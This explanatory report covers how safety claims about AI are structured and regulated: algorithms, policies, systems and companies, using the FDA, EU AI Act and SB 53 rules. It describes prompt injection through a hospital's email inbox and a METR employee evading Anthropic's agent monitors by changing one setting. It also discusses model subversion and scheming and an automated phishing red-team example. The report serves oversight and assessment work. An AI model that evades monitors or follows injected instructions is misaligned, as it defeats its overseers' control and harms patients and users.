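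RobotCorp makes robots that share a workspace with people, in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. RobotCorp already has a safety case for code written by people, so the team had to deal only with the new risks of the agent scheming or making mistakes. The risk of physical injury had to be very low, and faults in the agent's code had to cost less than $10 million.

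DeepMind's case was little use to the researchers. It covered deployment inside Google, where DeepMind could make assumptions about the quality of oversight that RobotCorp couldn't make. It also concerned only severe harm, which they took to mean losses above $1 billion. Even if the case were sound, it wouldn't cover losses between $10 million and $1 billion, or a robot crushing one worker's hand.

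The team responded by changing what they were trying to show. They dropped the assumption about oversight they had inherited from DeepMind and limited the agent to the product development team. They widened the system to include RobotCorp's whole software development process and the robots' working environment, which gave them more places to add controls. They still couldn't justify using the agent, because they had no evidence that the new controls would be adequate. So they replaced the decision to deploy it with a less critical one, whether to invest in developing the controls and gathering that evidence.

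The team found further gaps when they compared their case with guidance on insider threats from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. They hadn't considered that the agent might influence RobotCorp's employees or help a malicious one get access to systems and data. They also had to consider how quickly anyone would respond after detecting a problem, and what to do about code in robots that customers had already bought, since switching off the agent doesn't remove the code it has written.

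The exercise took a small team 12 weeks and used no real robots or test data, so it doesn't show whether a coding agent would be safe at such a company. It is better evidence of what customers need. A component safety case would have to be exact about what its figures measure, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer states that its agent introduces a dangerous fault in at most 1 change per 10,000, and RobotCorp makes 20,000 changes a year. If the figure describes the agent's work before anyone reviews it, RobotCorp can expect up to two faults a year. Its own reviewers might catch 99% of these, leaving one fault about every 50 years. But if the developer measured the rate after its own expert reviewers had finished, RobotCorp may face two faults a year even with equally good reviewers, which is 100 times as many, and more if its reviewers are worse.

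The developer would therefore have to state which weights, harness, tools and checks the figure covers, which is nearly the same information the reviewers of DeepMind's case had asked for. The developer would also have to say when the figure stops being valid, since an update to the model could make it wrong.

### From the whole to the training of a part

*AMLAS-RL* (July 2025) starts with a system whose use is known and a component that nobody has trained yet, whereas a component safety case starts with a finished component and works out where it can be used safely. The paper adapts AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, to reinforcement learning. AMLAS has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. It was written for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning,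 the agent generates its own data by acting, so the training environment and the reward take over much of the dataset's role.

The example that runs through *AMLAS-RL* is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without a collision. Some invented numbers show how a requirement on the vehicle becomes a requirement on training:

1. The system requirement is that the vehicle must not hit anything. At its top speed it needs 0.5 metres to stop, and its sensors can be wrong by 0.1 metres.
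2. The requirement on the policy is therefore to start braking whenever an obstacle ahead appears to be within 0.6 metres.
3. The designers choose a reward that penalises late braking, and a simulator that often puts obstacles near that distance.
4. They test the trained policy on layouts that it didn't meet in training.
5. They install it in the vehicle and check that the real brakes and sensors behave as the simulator assumed.

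Each step produces a claim that needs its own evidence. The first claim is about the vehicle and its surroundings, the second and fourth are about the policy, and the third is about the learning algorithm. The method is iterative because a later step can show that an earlier requirement was wrong. If the fifth step shows that worn brakes need 0.7 metres, the designers have to either change the requirement to 0.8 and then train and test again, or lower the vehicle's top speed.

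This gives training a definite place in a safety case, which the four arguments for frontier AI do not. A reviewer who asks why the simulator has so many obstacles at 0.6 metres can trace the choice back to the vehicle's stopping distance. This is possible because someone knows the vehicle before training begins. The developer of a general-purpose model has no equivalent of a stopping distance to start from, and RobotCorp, which does know its robots, has no say in how Gemini is trained.

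## What regulators and researchers do under each answer

Google trained the model without knowing the robots, and RobotCorp, which knew them, had no say in the training. Regulators have dealt with this division of knowledge in different ways. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a method of updating a medical model. The European Union has separate rules for models and for the systems built on them, and California's law is mostly about the company.

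This example follows one change through all of these rules. Suppose a firm sells hospitals software that reads chest scans and puts the most urgent ones first. The software runs on a general-purpose model that the firm licensed from an AI developer and fine-tuned. The firm now wants to connect the software to the department's email so it can read referral letters and alert the doctor on call.

The weights stay the same, but strangers can now write to the model. If the inbox receives 2,000 outside messages a day, 1 in 1,000 contains hidden instructions, and the model follows 2% of those instructions, it will act on a stranger's instructions about 15 times a year.

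### Approving updates in advance

Makers of medical devices in the US generally need a new FDA submission for each significant change to a device, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. This suits a locked model, whose weights don't change after FDA review, but is slow and expensive for a model that the maker wants to retrain regularly.

The alternative is a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks the maker to describe the changes it plans, how it will develop, validate and implement them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's marketing submission, and the maker can then carry out the planned changes without applying again.

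When a plan covers retraining, the FDA accepts a procedure before anyone has seen the models it will produce. This is the closest any of these regulators comes to certifying a learning algorithm. As with a Seldonian algorithm, much of the protection comes from a test that can reject the resulting model. But the guidance doesn't require a proof, and the FDA still reviews the first version of the device.

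Because the plan covers a series of updates, a reviewer can ask about their combined risk, which might be missed if each update were reviewed separately. Suppose the firm will retrain its model ten times and check each version with a test that accepts 5% of substandard versions. If all ten versions were substandard, the chance of at least one passing would be about 40%. With a test that accepts only 0.5%, that chance would fall to about 5%.

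These plans work best when the firm controls the training. If an outside AI developer replaces the underlying model, the firm can describe in advance only how it will test the new model, not how the developer made it.

A plan to retrain on new scans wouldn't cover adding email access. The firm could have listed email access among its planned changes, but it would have needed a way to validate the change, such as trials with hostile messages. Otherwise, it has to decide whether the change is significant enough to require a new submission. The firm would struggle to argue that it isn't, because a stranger's message could alter the order in which doctors see patients.

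### Models and systems in Europe

The EU's AI Act sets different duties for developers of general-purpose models and suppliers of AI systems. A model's developer must document the model, tell firms that build on it what it can and can't do, and publish a summary of its training data. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

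Under the EU AI Act, the duties that apply to an AI system depend on its intended purpose, the use its supplier describes in the instructions and sales material. Some purposes, such as ranking job applicants, make a system high-risk. The supplier must then manage the system's risks, test it for that purpose, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The organisation that uses it must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works.

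These duties can move from one organisation to another. A hospital that uses an ordinary chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The chatbot itself has not changed, so a rule based only on the model would not account for the new use.

Fine-tuning can also create new duties, but the threshold is high. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a model provider if, as a rough guide, the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Compute is easy to measure but a poor indicator of safety. Researchers have made models dishonest by contaminating only a few percent of the training data, and fine-tuning that does this might use a tiny fraction of the original compute.

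The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, summarised in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendment keeps the Act's risk-based approach and mainly changes its deadlines, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems embedded in products, as the trade association Leaseurope reports.

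The timetable for the rules on general-purpose models did not change. Before the amendment took effect, ComplexDiscovery reported that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, would still take up its full enforcement role on August 2, 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment expands that role. In December 2026 the EU can therefore enforce its duties on general-purpose models, but not yet the high-risk rules, which are the ones that would address email. European medical device law still applies.

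Regulators also usually have expertise in one of these two areas. McDermid and colleagues give the example of coastguard agencies, which assess an AI system that plans voyages but have neither the legal power nor the staff to study general-purpose models. They suggest that national AI regulators advise such agencies and look for dangers that span several agencies' areas, such as the same fault hitting the booking systems for trains, ships and aircraft at once. In the hospital example, a medical regulator would know what happens when a doctor sees an urgent scan late, but would probably need help judging how often a language model follows instructions in a hostile email.

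### The company as a fourth unit

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest AI developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to ZwillGen) to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework, which the law firm Latham & Watkins calls "enterprise-wide", must cover the company's governance and its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight (DLA Piper, 2025). The company must review it at least once a year and publish any "material modification" within 30 days, though the law doesn't define that term.

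Part of SB 53 still concerns individual models. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Other duties apply on a schedule or after an incident. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

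A company can be unsafe even if each of its models is acceptable where it runs. Suppose a developer uses agents in 200 separate internal projects, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident per quarter. If the projects are independent, the company has about a 2% chance of at least one serious accident each quarter. The developer might accept the risk of each project but find 2% too high. The company's total risk also rises as it starts new projects, even if it never trains another model.

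According to Goodwin (2025), SB 53 covers only extreme harm, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously hurts more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion worth of property. Reordered scans in one hospital probably wouldn't meet that threshold. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of the law's rules, such as failing to report an incident, but these penalties don't compensate anyone who was harmed.

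Some voluntary assessments also cover whole companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of misalignment in agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR describes the exercise as periodic and based on the company rather than on a particular model or release.

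METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports. METR (2026) covers a section of the February 2026 report about the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research. METR saw five passages left out of the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The risk itself could still have been low, since METR was criticizing the argument. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the review seems to have had some effect.

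### Outside assessors in the laboratory

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through an interface shortly before release. OpenAI has supported tests of early versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that many risks depend as much on a company's controls and habits as on the model.

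*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that no evaluation of the weights alone would have found. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify an agent's traffic, which made the system much less likely to check that traffic. METR called the flaw highly non-obvious to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

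An assessor inside the company can examine every kind of claim. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, by which it means a model's attempts to undermine the methods for aligning and controlling it or its successors:

- Training did not reward subversion. This is about the learning algorithm.
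- Strong evaluations suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion. This is about the trained policy.
- The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment. This is about what the policy did in one environment.
- Someone would detect subversive reasoning. This depends on both the monitors and whether the model's reasoning stays legible.

The third claim needs the fourth, because a clean record means little if nobody would have noticed an attempt.

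Both Anthropic and OpenAI now let in assessors of this kind. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

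METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other AI developers. This may well be true, and METR was able to disclose which redactions mattered. But readers have to rely largely on METR's judgement, because they can't check how it got from that evidence to its conclusions, and METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

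OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors' tasks are fairly narrow. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for subversion in training, evaluations and internal deployment (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

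Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't already approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but says the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

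The restrictions matter most for claims about the company. An assessor can learn a lot about a set of weights without talking to anyone, but to find out whether staff respond to a monitor's warnings, they need to speak to the staff, preferably people management didn't choose. In OpenAI's case, some employees had seen agents using a message board in May, but the people who dealt with the agents' activity in July didn't know about it.

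### Email access under each rule

| Unit and rule | What leads to a new assessment | Who has the evidence | Who answers for a failure | Email for the scan software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: FDA change plan | A significant change outside the plan | Device maker | Device maker | Probably a new submission |
| Policy: AI Act, model rules | A new model or very heavy retraining | Model developer and testers it admits | Model developer | Nothing, as the weights are the same |
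| System: AI Act, high-risk rules | A new purpose, or an unplanned change that affects compliance | System supplier and the hospital | Supplier, and the hospital for how it uses the system | Probably a new assessment, once the rules apply |
| Organisation: SB 53 | The calendar, an incident or a new model | AI developer and assessors it admits | AI developer | Nothing |

The AI developer may never find out that the hospital software reads email. SB 53 would be more relevant if the developer gave its own agents access to employees' email, because the developer has to explain in its framework how it manages risks from internal use. Even then, the quarterly summaries the law requires cover "any assessment" of those risks. Email might not appear in the next summary unless the framework requires a new assessment when agents get new permissions.

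The scan software is also a favourable case, because hospitals buy it as a medical device. Suppose instead that a small business connects an ordinary office assistant to its email. The business makes no medical device, its assistant probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act, and it isn't a frontier developer. None of these four rules would require anyone to reassess the assistant, although the same hostile messages could reach it. Connecting the assistant to email may therefore change the risk more than any other decision, without review by a regulator and without the person responsible ever having read a safety evaluation.

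### What each claim asks of researchers

A claim about a learning algorithm needs either a theorem or results from many training runs. If every one of n independent runs produces an acceptable policy, the 95% upper bound on the algorithm's failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Training runs, all acceptable | Highest plausible share of bad runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

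The race car that learned to drive around tyres stayed within its cost limit in all three runs. Without the proof behind the method, those runs would be consistent with a method that fails more than half the time. A single well-behaved frontier model is even weaker evidence about its training method, and no developer will train 59 of them to test it. Researchers who want to improve training methods therefore prove theorems, or train many small models and argue that the results also apply to large ones. That argument is often the weakest part of the work, because a large model may be able to do things that no small one can.

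To assess claims about a trained policy, researchers develop evaluations and interpretability methods. They need only one model, but they have to repeat much of the work for the next one. Unless the weights are public, they also need access that only the developer can give. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Others can rerun a repeatable test on later models and compare the results.

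Claims about the environment require engineering and incident data. McDermid and colleagues want to adapt the HAZOP method, in which engineers use standard prompts such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than" to think of ways a process could go wrong. For the hospital's email, the software might fail to alert the doctor, send a patient's results to a stranger, send so many alerts that staff ignore them, or alert the wrong doctor.

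Such hazards are hard to connect to what researchers know about models in general. For example, researchers know that models often do worse on data unlike their training data. An engineer preparing a self-driving car trained in France for use in Germany needs to know something more specific, such as whether the road signs have the same meaning and are large enough for the car to read in time. McDermid and colleagues call for research into general classes of AI error that engineers could apply to particular settings. They also want software to do much of this analysis, since people can't do it by hand for every use of a general-purpose model.

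Two nominally different models trained on the same data are likely to share limitations, so researchers who use one model to monitor another need to measure how often both miss the same thing.

Incident reports could provide much of the missing evidence about real environments, but the reporting rules leave gaps. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical incidents within 15 days. These reports won't show how many wrong emails an agent at a small firm sends, or how many it sends correctly, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without both numbers.

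### Red teaming as early warning

Red teaming usually means attacking a model to find behaviour that its developer should fix. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that red teaming can't usefully test whether people can misuse a model, because they always can. They want red teams to find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare. For example, a team might build a system that scans a target's social media profiles, writes a phishing email, takes over the account, steals information and hides the traces. If the system works, email providers and companies know to prepare for such attacks. The defences would nearly always be outside the model.

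They think third parties should lead this work because developers can be better off not knowing about some risks. A developer that finds its model gives a dangerous answer can train the model not to and avoid bad press. If it builds a successful attack out of harmless-looking requests, it may have no such remedy, and would then have to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model that helps attackers. They also criticise an OpenAI study of biological threats that compared access to a language model with access to the internet. That was a better comparison than earlier studies had made, but the study didn't test whether AI could help someone obtain a laboratory, materials and equipment.

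The argument about incentives is sound, but it leaves out some remedies that developers now have. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, and Z.AI gave vetted security partners a look at GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights. A developer that finds a new kind of attack can delay a release and warn defenders. But it loses sales or time with each of these steps, so it still has a reason to search less thoroughly for attacks than an outsider would.

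Outsiders have their own biases. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2024 that, until recently, much of the evidence on biological risks from language models had come from groups funded by a few effective altruism organisations. A red team that depends on one funder may be reluctant to report that the funder's main worry is exaggerated.

Early warning would also change what counts as a good result. A developer testing a model for release hopes that the attack fails, but in an early-warning exercise, an attack that succeeds six months before criminals can copy it is useful if somebody acts on it in that time. The hospital's software supplier would benefit from knowing that a new model can write emails that take over its assistant, but under current rules nobody has a clear duty to tell the supplier.

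### Does each group prefer the unit it controls?

People who work on AI safety may favour claims that suit their own skills or interests. Narayanan and Kapoor think the idea that safety belongs to the model is convenient for researchers as well as companies, because it would let them apply their technical methods to safety. The same suspicion applies to learning theorists, who have tools for proving things about algorithms, and to safety engineers, who have tools for analysing systems in use.

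A company's control over its own assessment raises a similar worry. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication. Time to fix a security flaw is reasonable, since publishing it at once would help attackers. But when a company helps choose the questions, good results are weaker evidence about the questions it left out. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors have access to any information they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing, and that they publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

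Sometimes a group has a reason to locate safety in something that another group controls. A hospital would probably like a model's developer to certify that the model is safe to connect to email, because the developer would then share the blame for an accident. The developer would rather give the environment answer, that safety depends on how the hospital uses the model, and it has a financial interest in doing so.

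Having a motive doesn't make a group's argument wrong. People often choose a field because they already think it matters, and the people who know a subject's weaknesses are usually its specialists. Readers can learn more from how a group treats evidence against its own interest. For instance, OpenAI's statement that it can't yet rely on alignment alone during research is more credible because doing so would save it money.

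Accepting unwelcome evidence is harder when only some companies let anyone collect it. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments can expose a well-intentioned developer to lawsuits and bad publicity while protecting a rival that refuses. Illinois has gone beyond a voluntary scheme with SB 315, which they report requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to independently audit their compliance with the law.
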